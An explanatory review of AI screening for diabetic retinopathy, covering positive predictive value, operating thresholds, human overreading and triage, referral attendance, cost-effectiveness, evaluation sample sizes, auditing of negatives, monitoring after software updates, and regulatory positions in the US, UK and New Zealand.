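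Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, used 6,904 photographs to test a workflow in which retina specialists read only the images the AI had called positive. The specialists' DR workload fell to between 7.3% and 8.0% of the images, but sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4% because no specialist saw the cases the AI had wrongly called negative. VUNO, a Korean medical AI company, employed at least one of the researchers.

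The Mayo Clinic in the United States has used human overreading with IDx-DR in its primary care telemedicine programme. *Reliable AI System for DR Screening* (Seminara) summarises a review of 1,052 of the programme's patients. The software could grade 965 of them and flagged 138 as positive. Human readers confirmed 38 of those positives (27.5%), and specificity was 89.2%. Overreading therefore spared about 100 people a full examination with dilated pupils.

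The reported sensitivity and NPV were both 100%, but the human overreading was also the reference standard, so the study could not detect the readers' mistakes, including any they shared with the software. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023) notes that other retinal disease also counted as a positive result, so some of the confirmed positives may not have been DR.

### Raising the operating threshold

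A higher operating threshold reduces false positives without extra staff, but misses more disease. Poschkamp and colleagues measured this trade-off at the Karlsburg diabetes hospital by lowering the threshold. The software they used, RetCAD, scores each eye from 0 to 5, and its maker, Thirona, treats 2 as the start of moderate DR. Among 1,618 patients with photographs, a threshold of 2 detected only 70% of those found to have moderate or worse DR on a dilated eye examination. The researchers tried a threshold of 1.02, which maximised the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), and then chose 0.1 to catch more cases.

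The published percentages and referral totals give these counts:

| Score above which the patient is referred | Sensitivity | Specificity | True positives | False positives | Missed cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.6% | 69.1% | 250 | 418 | 17 | 37% |
| 1.02 | 86.9% | 82.7% | 232 | 234 | 35 | 50% |
| 2 | 70.4% | 93.9% | 188 | 83 | 79 | 69% |

In the table, raising the cut-off increases PPV but misses more cases. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.02 avoids 184 false positives and misses 18 more cases, or about ten false positives avoided per additional missed case. Raising it from 1.02 to 2 avoids only 3.4 per additional missed case. A cut-off of 0.1 suits someone willing to do 20 examinations to find one case, and 1.02 suits someone willing to do only five. The maker's setting has the highest PPV but suits only those who would accept four or fewer.

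About one in six of these patients had referable disease. At 1% prevalence, the same sensitivities and specificities would give PPVs of 3%, 5% and 10%, so even at the strictest setting, nine in ten positives would be false.

Poschkamp and colleagues recommend setting the threshold once, on a representative local sample, before a service starts. They chose their cut-offs and measured accuracy on the same patients, so performance in new patients could be somewhat worse. Clinics cannot adjust the threshold on IDx-DR because it reports only grades, not the underlying score.

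### Retaking poor photographs

Retakes and pupil-widening drops mainly reduce referrals for unreadable photographs. At the Mayo Clinic, IDx-DR could grade 580 of 1,052 patients (55%) without drops. Staff gave drops to 440 of the other 472 and photographed them again, which brought the total graded to 965 (92%). The increase was largest among patients aged 70 and over, from 31% to 85%.

Without the drops, a clinic that referred every ungradable patient would have sent 472 people to a specialist for that reason alone. If the software had flagged the same share of gradable patients as it did with drops, it would have added about 83 referrals, for a total of about 555, or 53% of everyone screened. With drops, the total would be 225 (87 ungradable patients and 138 positives), or 21%. Seminara does not report any harm from the drops, but 440 patients needed a second round of photography, which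 takes staff time.

Better photographs may do less for the PPV itself. In Denmark, Krogh and colleagues still found many false positives after they excluded poor images.

### False alarms over ten years

People with diabetes attend screening repeatedly, so a small chance of a false alarm at each visit adds up. With 92% specificity and independent errors, a person who never develops referable DR has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of at least one false positive in ten yearly screens. Screening every two years over the same period would reduce that chance to 34%. Yearly screening with the independent second reader described above would reduce it to about 4%.

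Errors are unlikely to be independent from year to year. Drusen usually persist, so software that misclassifies them as exudates this year will probably do so again, but a smudge on the lens may be gone by the next patient. The table compares three patterns of error in 1,000 people who stay free of referable DR, all with 92% specificity.

| Pattern of errors | People with at least one false alarm in ten years | Total false alarms |
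|---|---|---|
| Independent each year | 566 | 800 |
| 100 people have a look-alike that the software flags 60% of the time | 281 | 800 |
| The software flags the same 80 people every year | 80 | 800 |

The eye clinic's workload is the same in each row. But in the middle row, the people with look-alikes would average six false alarms each, and some might reasonably stop responding. Persistent errors are easier to manage, however, because a reader with last year's photographs and the specialist's diagnosis could recognise the same drusen and cancel the referral. Midland and Lodi tested each patient once, so their results cannot show which pattern is closest to reality.

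### Whether people with positive results reach an eye clinic

A correct referral helps only if the patient attends the appointment. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues pooled six studies in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (2026) and found that patients were 1.9 times as likely to attend after AI-assisted screening as under existing arrangements (95% interval 1.2 to 3.0), an absolute difference of 24 percentage points. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low because results varied widely between studies and publication bias was possible. Most of the studies also added something besides AI, such as education, text reminders or a phone call to book the appointment, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the AI.

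The ACCESS trial in the United States randomised young people with diabetes to either an AI eye examination during a diabetes visit or education and a referral to an eye care provider. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that 100% of the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the control group. Much of that gap is due to the trial's design, because the AI group could complete the examination without going anywhere else.

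Attendance at an eye clinic was 64% (16 of 25) after an abnormal AI result and 22% (18 of 83) in the control group. The comparison is uneven because everyone in the control group received a referral, whether or not they had disease. About the same number of young people reached an eye clinic in each group, but those in the AI group had all had an abnormal result. That is a better use of the clinic's appointments, provided that enough of those results were correct.

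RAIDERS, a Rwandan trial, tested whether giving people their results sooner increased referral attendance. AI graded everyone, and the researchers randomised 275 people with referable results. One group got their results immediately, and the other got them by text message and phone three to five days later, after human grading. Attendance was 51.5% (70 of 136) with immediate results and 39.6% (55 of 139) with delayed ones. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.00 to 2.61, only just excludes no difference.

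Attendance after referral can be high even when many of those attending had false positives. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* describes a trial that avoids this problem because its main outcome is attendance among people with true referable DR. The plan is to randomise 2,364 people to either an immediate AI result with counselling or the usual result by phone, typically two to four weeks later.

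The 2026 Johns Hopkins study by Leong and colleagues is harder to interpret. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026), it covered 3,745 adults who visited the Wilmer Eye Institute for a DR evaluation, 393 after AI screening and 3,352 after an ordinary referral from primary care. African American patients made up 64.9% of the AI group and 44.4% of the other group. Under 1% of each group had Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

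If everyone in the study had already come to the eye institute, the study cannot show what proportion of people with positive results attended. The Ophthalmologist describes the 3,745 as patients referred there, which would be a different group. The researchers matched patients on demographic and clinical characteristics, but the clinics that adopted the AI may still have differed from the others in ways that affected who came to the institute. The finding is consistent with AI screening helping more African American patients reach specialist care, but does not prove that it did. One of the researchers, Michael Abràmoff, is an investor in and director of Digital Diagnostics, which sells IDx-DR.

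### Autonomous use or triage

One argument for triage is that PPV is much higher after a second reading. Retinal Physician also cites surveys in England's screening programme and in low-resource settings, which found that patients and practitioners supported AI if human oversight remained. In a programme that already employs graders, triage also saves money, an estimated £8 million to £10 million a year for the NHS.

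The main argument for autonomous use is speed. Digital Diagnostics' *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* describes a Californian programme in which the AI workflow gave results within 48 hours, while workflows with human readers took up to seven days. Leigh and colleagues report that the follow-up rate in this programme was 35.5% with AI and 12.0% with human grading, but the human-graded period came first, so other changes may have contributed to the difference.

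The Rwandan attendance rates allow a rough comparison of the two approaches for the ten hypothetical Midland clinics, assuming that people with true and false positives are equally likely to attend and that the second reading takes several days.

| | Cases referred | Cases reaching the eye clinic | False positives reaching the eye clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, immediate result | 20 | 10.3 | 77 |
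| Second reader, delayed result | 18 | 7.1 | 3 |

The delayed second reading prevents 74 unnecessary visits but loses about three cases, which is roughly 23 visits avoided for each case lost. A service with long queues for treatment might accept that more readily than one with plenty of appointments. If the second reader could report while the patient was still in the clinic, most of the loss would disappear and triage would clearly be better for most services.

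Payment rules also influence the choice. Cataract & Refractive Surgery Today's *AI Beyond the Clinic* (2026) explains that since 2021 an American billing code has covered autonomous retinal imaging without a physician's interpretation. A small practice can therefore bill for the AI result without finding someone to read the images.

### Cost-effectiveness

Economic studies estimate the cost of these trade-offs over many years, usually with simulated patients. They measure health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 operating thresholds of one AI model by simulating 30 years of annual screening for 251,535 people in a Chinese programme, 7.4% of whom had referable DR.

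| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost compared with the most accurate | QALYs compared with the most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest saving | 88.2% | 90.3% | −$5.5 million | −1,490 |
| Most accurate | 93.3% | 87.7% | – | – |
| Best value | 96.3% | 80.4% | +$14.8 million | +839 |

At 8% prevalence, the best-value setting had a PPV of 30%, compared with 40% for the most accurate setting. It was more sensitive and found 604 more cases, but it also produced 16,909 more false positives, or 28 for each extra case. In net benefit terms, the simulation supported a threshold of about 3%. Requiring a PPV of at least 50% would have excluded both settings.

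The gain per person was small, about 1.2 days in full health for $59. The result depends on Chinese prices and a willingness to pay up to $30,828 per QALY. Wang and colleagues found that a lower limit on willingness to pay favoured settings with lower sensitivity. False positives would also add more to costs in countries where specialist examinations are more expensive.

Of the 18 studies in the 2025 cost review by Leigh and colleagues, 13 had results favourable to AI, three were neutral and two were unfavourable. In a Singapore model, AI with human review of positives had the highest PPV and the lowest cost, at $62 per patient, compared with $66 for AI alone and $77 for human grading. The software was cheap, but its specificity was 81.8%, and the unreviewed false positives cost more than paying a person to review the positive results.

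In Shanghai, AI was not cost-effective compared with remote human grading. It cost only 50 cents less per screening ($9.60 against $10.10), and its sensitivity in the model was 80.5%, while human graders were assumed to make no mistakes. Chen and Chen note that the AI programme's value improved when more patients followed through on referrals.

Assumptions about follow-up can affect cost-effectiveness more than specificity does. In an American model of EyeArt in low-income patients, AI was cost-effective with a specificity of only 65.7%. The model assumed that 54.9% of patients would follow up after AI screening, compared with 11.5% under usual care. Most of the 18 studies did not allow for better follow-up after AI screening and so, according to the review, may have underestimated AI's value.

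Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann (2026), in *Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams*, estimate that AI screening in American health systems would find 3.6 to 3.8 times as many true cases as examinations by eye care professionals, and that 7.5 to 8 times as many patients would start treatment. However, the best option depended on patient volume and budget. For a large health system willing to spend $800 per patient over five years, examinations by eye care professionals were best at every patient volume tested. At $3,500, AI on a fixed camera was best for sites screening more than 1,393 patients, while remote human grading of photographs from a handheld camera was best for smaller sites.

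## What an evaluation has to measure

Because published PPVs transfer poorly from one clinic to another, a clinic has to measure the software's performance on its own patients before acting on the results, and keep measuring afterwards. Both the initial and the ongoing measurements are harder when prevalence is low.

### Before use: the silent trial

*Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) sets out the evidence that the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the NHS on screening, would look for. The first step is large tests on stored photographs, which are cheap. The second is a silent trial, also called a parallel run, in which nobody acts on the software's results. Only then would a service let the software affect patients, ideally in a randomised trial or by switching clinics over in stages.

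The silent trial is the first of these that can measure PPV under the conditions where a clinic will use the software. It can also reveal faults that a test on stored photographs would miss. Macdonald and colleagues mention that accuracy might drop when a system moves from a research server into the everyday workflow, and that stored photographs may no longer reflect current patients and procedures.

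The trial should include every consecutive patient whom the service would normally screen, photographed by the usual staff with the usual cameras. Before it starts, the researchers should write down the target disease, the operating threshold and how they will handle ungradable photographs. If they choose a threshold after seeing the results, they will tend to pick one that suits these patients by chance.

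The choice of reference standard also needs care. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review of the evidence, notes that the reference standard in the London evaluation of eight systems favoured the first human grader. If the first grader misses disease in a photograph that nobody re-reads, the reference standard records no disease, and software that detects it is marked as giving a false positive. In a silent trial, evaluators can reduce this problem by sending photographs on which the software and graders disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree, to readers who know neither result.

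The main result should be a table of counts. Here is one for an invented silent trial of 2,000 people.

| | Referable DR | Mild DR | No DR | Ungradable to the human readers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 52 | 60 | 84 | 6 | 202 |
| AI negative | 5 | 125 | 1,476 | 4 | 1,610 |
| AI ungradable | 3 | 15 | 120 | 50 | 188 |
| Total | 60 | 200 | 1,680 | 60 | 2,000 |

Among people whom both the software and the readers could grade, PPV is 27% (52 of 196). If the service also refers everyone the software cannot grade, 55 of its 390 referrals (14%) have confirmed referable disease. The false-positive rate is 32% in people with mild DR and 5% in people with none, so another clinic could adjust the overall rate to its own mix of patients. The table also shows that the software gave an all-clear to four people whose photographs the readers could not grade.

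Because these are consecutive patients, the researchers can calculate the interval for PPV directly from the 196 positives. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives 21% to 33%. The interval for sensitivity (52 of 57) is wider, at 81% to 96%, even though the trial screened 2,000 people.

A silent trial has two practical limits. First, some systems show the camera operator a message to retake a poor photograph, and if the trial hides that message, it will overstate the share of patients with ungradable photographs. One solution is to show staff the quality message and hide only the disease result. Second, many American primary care clinics have no existing screening for the trial to run alongside, so they would have to pay for human readings or eye examinations for everyone in the trial, including people with negative results.

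### How many patients

The usual 95% interval for sensitivity extends 1.96 × √[*Se* × (1 − *Se*) / *n*] on either side of the estimate, where *n* is the number of people with the disease. Setting that distance equal to a chosen margin *d* and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 1.96² × *Se* × (1 − *Se*) / *d*²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 140 people with disease. At 1% prevalence, an evaluation would have to screen about 14,000 people to find them, or more than 15,000 if a tenth have ungradable photographs. The Midland practice, which screened 193 people in six months, would need about 36 years to screen 14,000.

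The same formula works for specificity, with *n* as the number of people without the disease. A margin of five points around a specificity of 92% requires only 114 of them, but it is too wide to be useful at 1% prevalence, because a specificity of 87% would give a PPV of 6.5% and one of 97% would give 23%. A margin of one point requires about 2,830 people without the disease and gives a PPV between 9% and 11.5%.

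For PPV, *n* is the number of positive results. The next table gives the total number of people to screen to estimate each measure, assuming a test with 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity to within 5 points | Specificity to within 1 point | PPV to within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13,800 | 2,900 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 2,800 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 1,400 | 3,100 | 2,300 |

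At 1% prevalence, PPV seems to need the smallest study, partly because five points is a wide margin around a PPV of 10%, spanning one correct positive in 20 to about one in seven. A margin of two points would require about 10,000 people. With a trial of 1,600 people, an eye clinic could still estimate roughly how many unnecessary referrals to expect, but the trial would include only about 16 people with the disease, too few for a good estimate of how much disease the software misses.

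To report results separately for different groups of patients, an evaluation needs enough cases in each group. If 140 cases are divided equally among three ethnic groups, the margin of error for sensitivity in each group is almost nine percentage points. According to Macdonald and colleagues, the studies in North East London included at least 25,000 screening visits from each of the three main ethnic groups.

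### Ways to test fewer people

One solution is enrichment with a known sampling rate. Suppose a service has 10,000 patients, of whom 2,000 had mild retinopathy at their last screen and 8,000 had none. It tests all 2,000 patients with mild retinopathy but only a random 1,000 of the others, so each person tested from the larger group represents eight patients.

| Last screen | Tested | Weight | Referable cases | Cases the AI caught | False positives |
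|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild retinopathy | 2,000 | 1 | 76 | 68 | 385 |
| Clear | 1,000 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 50 |
| Raw total | 3,000 | | 79 | 71 | 435 |
| Weighted total | 10,000 | | 100 | 92 | 785 |

The study finds 79 cases among 3,000 people, whereas a random sample of 3,000 would have contained about 30. The raw counts give a specificity of 85% and a PPV of 14%. The weighted counts give a specificity of 92% and a PPV of 10.5%, which are the figures to expect in the whole service.

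Macdonald and colleagues warn that enriched collections cannot replace large consecutive cohorts, because they distort the mix of patients and make specificity and cost-effectiveness hard to assess. Weighting addresses much of this problem, but only if the researchers know what fraction of each group they sampled. It also makes the sensitivity estimate depend heavily on a few cases. If the software had missed one of the three cases in people with clear eyes, its weighted sensitivity would have been 84% instead of 92%.

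A service could also measure sensitivity and specificity in separate studies. It could measure sensitivity by running the software on stored photographs from its last 140 or so consecutive referable cases, and specificity in a silent trial of about 2,900 people. Together the two studies require about 3,000 sets of photographs instead of 14,000. If the stored cases leave out borderline ones, sensitivity will look too high. The stored cases exclude any disease that the human graders missed at the time, so the study cannot show whether the software tends to miss the same eyes.

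Evaluators can then calculate PPV from the measured sensitivity and specificity and the clinic's prevalence, but the prevalence is uncertain too. A silent trial of 2,900 people at 1% prevalence would find about 29 cases, which is consistent with a true prevalence of 0.7% to 1.4%. Even if sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the PPV could then be anywhere from 7% to 14%. An established programme can estimate prevalence more precisely from several years of its own referral records.

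Clinics can also pool their results. Fourteen clinics that screened 1,000 people each would reach 14,000 in a year or two. However, clinics differ, and treating all the patients as one group makes the pooled result look too precise. If true specificity varied between clinics with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, the pooled estimate would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, compared with 0.45 if the researchers ignored the differences. Adding clinics would reduce that margin, but screening more people at the same 14 would barely change it. Each clinic should still report its own false positives, since its specificity could easily be five points away from the average.

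### After launch: auditing the negatives

Once a service acts on the results, its routine records give the PPV but not the sensitivity. To estimate sensitivity, someone has to read the photographs from a random sample of the negatives. Readers should see these mixed with positives and without the AI result. Otherwise the AI result may influence their reading, which Macdonald and colleagues call anchoring bias.

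Suppose a service screens 10,000 people in a year at 1% prevalence. With 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity, the software flags 882 people, 90 of them correctly. It clears the other 9,118, ten of whom have referable disease. The service reads a random sample of 300 negatives and finds no disease.

Finding no disease in a sample of 300 negatives is compatible with up to about 1% of all negatives having it. This follows from the "rule of three", which puts the upper 95% confidence limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* results with no events. One per cent of the 9,118 negatives is about 90 missed cases, so the software might have caught only 90 of 180 cases, a sensitivity of 50%.

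Poor software could also pass the same audit. Software that missed half of the 100 cases would produce a sample of 300 with no missed cases about one time in five. Even software that classified everyone as healthy would do so about one time in 20.

To estimate sensitivity, the service has to weight the sample. Each of the 300 negatives stands for about 30, so one missed case in the sample implies about 30 in the whole group. The estimated sensitivity is 100% if the readers find no missed cases, 75% if they find one and 60% if they find two. A sample of this size cannot produce an estimate between 75% and 100%, although the true sensitivity is 90%.

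English graders already re-read 10% of the photographs that the first grader calls clear. Under the same rule here, readers would check about 912 negatives a year, each representing ten, and find about one missed case. Estimating sensitivity to within five percentage points would require screening about 126,000 people and re-reading about 11,500 negatives. That is almost as many negatives as readers would check in a single study that verified all 14,000 participants. A random audit therefore spreads the work over several years but hardly reduces it, which makes it feasible for a national programme but not for a group of small clinics.

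The service can estimate the number of missed cases more precisely, with the same number of readings, by concentrating its audit on the negatives most likely to be wrong. Suppose that the tenth of negatives with the highest AI scores contains eight of the ten missed cases. Reading all of those negatives and a random tenth of the rest takes about 1,730 readings. The variance of the estimate is then less than half what it would be if readers chose the same number of negatives at random. This requires software that reports its underlying score, which IDx-DR does not. The patient's last screening result could be a weaker substitute.

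The 2026 review for the UK National Screening Committee suggests checking more than 10% of the negatives, at least temporarily, when a service starts using AI. It also recommends analysing the disagreements that go to a third grader, to learn how the software's mistakes differ from people's. This is useful even in a small service, because ten missed cases are too few for a precise percentage but may be enough to show, for example, that most involve the macula.

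### When PPV falls

A drop in PPV may mean that something has gone wrong with the software, or only that fewer patients have the disease. An evaluator can usually tell which from the counts used to calculate PPV, but not from PPV alone. The next table starts from a service with 3% prevalence and changes one thing at a time.

| | True positives per 1,000 screened | False positives per 1,000 screened | PPV | Missed cases expected among 300 negatives |
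|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (90% sensitivity, 92% specificity) | 27 | 78 | 26% | 1.0 |
| Prevalence falls to 1.5% | 13.5 | 79 | 15% | 0.5 |
| Specificity falls to 84% | 27 | 155 | 15% | 1.1 |
| Sensitivity falls to 45% | 13.5 | 78 | 15% | 5.4 |

A fall in specificity can double the number of false positives per 1,000 people screened without changing the number of true positives. A fall in prevalence reduces the true positives and barely changes the false positives. In Scotland's first five years, prevalence fell from 7.0% to 4.3%, which would by itself have lowered the PPV of this test from 46% to 34%. Services should therefore track both counts per 1,000 screened, as well as the ratio between them.

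The last row shows the most dangerous change, because a manager could mistake it for good news. If the software starts to miss half of all cases, the true positives, false positives and PPV look almost exactly as they would if the disease had become rarer. Only an audit of the negatives can distinguish the two, and even a small one is useful. If sensitivity had fallen to 45%, readers checking 300 negatives would expect five or six missed cases and would almost certainly find at least one. A sample of 300 is therefore too small to measure sensitivity but may be enough to detect a large fall, at least at 3% prevalence.

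Monthly counts also vary by chance. At the starting point, a clinic that screens 500 people a month would expect about 39 false positives and would usually see between 27 and 51, so a jump to 78 would stand out within a month. The clinic would usually see between 6 and 21 true positives, so a halving to about seven could easily be chance. It would need about three months of data to be reasonably sure the drop was real.

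Brant and colleagues list changes in the camera environment, machine calibration and patient population as possible causes of a rise in false positives, and warn that an update meant to improve the software can make it worse. To find the cause, a service can first run a fixed set of old photographs through the current software. If the results differ from before, the software has changed. If they match, the service can compare cameras and sites, and look at what the specialists found in the people wrongly referred. More mild DR among them would suggest a change in the patients, while more glare or blur would suggest a problem with the photography.

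### Changes of software or camera

After an update, a service can run the old and new versions on the same stored photographs instead of repeating its whole evaluation every time. This is much more efficient than testing each version on different people, because only the photographs on which the two versions disagree affect the comparison.

Suppose a service runs the old and new versions of its software on the same 3,000 sets of photographs from people without referable disease. The old version flags 240 sets and the new one flags 300. The new version alone flags 100 of them, and the old version alone flags 40. The false-positive rate has risen by 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 2.8. If each version had read photographs from a different 3,000 people, the interval would have been almost twice as wide, at about 0.6 to 3.4. At 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity, a rise in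 the false-positive rate from 8% to 10% would lower PPV from 10.2% to 8.3%. The service would also have to run both versions on stored photographs from people with referable disease, to check whether the new one detects more of it.

A service cannot use old photographs to test the AI with a new camera, because they came from a different one. It needs to photograph the same patients with both cameras or run another silent trial. A new silent trial also seems necessary if the target disease changes or the clinic starts to screen a different kind of patient.

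The FDA reviewed a small study of how IDx-DR's results vary between operators and cameras. According to Innolitics, 24 participants provided 240 sets of images, and the results agreed 99.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the result depends little on who takes the photograph. However, 24 people cannot represent the full range of features that can be mistaken for diabetic retinopathy, and the FDA authorised the device for only one camera model, the Topcon NW400.

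### What the existing rules require

The FDA's special controls, the conditions that every retinal diagnostic device of this class must meet, require predictive values, a confidence interval for every performance measure, and testing under the expected conditions of use. Companies must measure how much results vary with the operator and camera, and must justify treating several samples from one patient, such as two eyes, as independent. They must also have a protocol that defines how large a change to the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. IDx's protocol specifies which changes to its algorithm would require a new submission to the FDA before sale.

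The FDA's controls set no minimum PPV and do not require a trial to match the prevalence in the clinics that will buy the device. The FDA authorised IDx-DR based on a partly enriched trial, so "anticipated conditions of use" evidently does not mean ordinary prevalence. A clinic therefore has to recalculate the predictive values in the device's labelling for its own prevalence.

Journals rely on reporting checklists such as STARD, last revised in 2015, for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Its items cover how researchers recruited participants, chose the sample size and handled indeterminate results, and include a table of test results against the reference standard. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension, adds items about the datasets, the software and possible bias against groups of patients. Readers could work out the PPV for their own clinics from a paper that followed both. But the checklists cover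 only how a study is described, so a study with two cases can meet every item.

Reviewers use another checklist, QUADAS-2, to judge the risk of bias in how a study selected patients, ran the test, chose its reference standard and handled missing results. Zhelev and colleagues applied it to their 43 studies. Common faults included convenience samples, the exclusion of poor photographs or technical failures, and reference grades from a single expert. They rated only six studies at low risk of bias in all four areas, five of them from the United Kingdom. Of the six, only Heydon and colleagues' parallel run of EyeArt tested a deep-learning system.

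Using QUADAS-2, Zhelev and colleagues rated the Midland study at low risk of bias for patient selection and the IDx-DR pivotal trial at high risk. These ratings are reasonable, because Midland recruited ordinary patients from an ordinary practice. But QUADAS-2 does not assess precision, so a study can be rated at low risk of bias and still be too small to answer the question. Midland had only two people with disease, while the IDx-DR trial had 198.

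### The UK position in 2026

The United Kingdom has asked for more evidence than the other authorities described here, and its advisers have been slower to approve AI. In May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend automated grading for the UK's screening programmes (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence in the diabetic eye*, 2026). It opened a consultation on the new evidence review until 3 August and planned to consider the responses before updating its recommendation.

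In the proposal under review, software would replace the first human grader, and people would still read the photographs it marked positive or ungradable and 10% of those it marked negative. The reviewers judged that some systems met the committee's accuracy criteria, but that the criteria for clinical effectiveness and cost-effectiveness were unmet. No study had compared the final grades from a pathway that starts with AI to those from one that starts with a human, and the reviewers found no UK economic evaluation published since 2020. They concluded that there was enough evidence for an in-service evaluation, meaning a trial within the working NHS programme.

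In the London data, EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC matched human graders' sensitivity for referable DR, including across age and ethnic groups. They also had three of the four lowest PPVs among the eight systems, between 17% and 26%. MONA had the highest PPV, at 47%, but did not meet the standard for sensitivity.

Macdonald and colleagues say that high specificity is less crucial in triage, where human graders can overturn false positives. But false positives give graders more to read and may change how they read. A second grader who receives hundreds of false alarms might start to dismiss real ones, or might defer to the software and refer too many people. The review therefore says the in-service evaluation should measure graders' behaviour, the accuracy of the whole pathway, workload, referrals and costs, with results broken down by centre, age, sex and ethnicity. It also calls for continued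 monitoring because most of these systems receive regular updates.

### New Zealand's pilot

A pilot in New Zealand shows that much can go wrong before a service has any PPV to monitor. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes 18 months of work on a project to bring screening to Pacific communities, where attendance was low. Seven primary care practices received mobile cameras, and kaiāwhina (lay health workers) learned to take the photographs. AI was meant to speed up grading and identify patients who needed to see a specialist early.

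The team first ran two commercial systems on stored New Zealand photographs. They used human grades as the reference standard, which was a problem because graders may refer patients out of caution. The tests also raised concerns about how well the software handled differences in retinal pigmentation, even though one of the systems had been developed with New Zealand data. New Zealand also has its own grading scale, and most available products follow American or British standards that do not map directly onto it. A local PPV would therefore depend on how one scale was converted to the other.

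Other difficulties had little to do with accuracy. The hospital's older computer systems could not share images with other services, and staff had to enter each patient's next screening date by hand. Some photographs were not good enough for the AI, so patients might have to come back for another session. The kaiāwhina needed several weeks of on-site support, more than the team had planned. Some staff worried about losing their jobs, and others about extra work or who would be liable for the software's mistakes.

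Dobson and colleagues give no sensitivity, specificity or PPV, so readers cannot tell from their account whether the software would have worked well for these patients. Dobson and the two colleagues belong to the health system's expert advisory group on AI and still favour using it. They argue that a "proof of value" evaluation where the software is meant to be used is essential, and that a full rollout without the pilot would probably have failed. In June 2026 the project team was still working through these problems.
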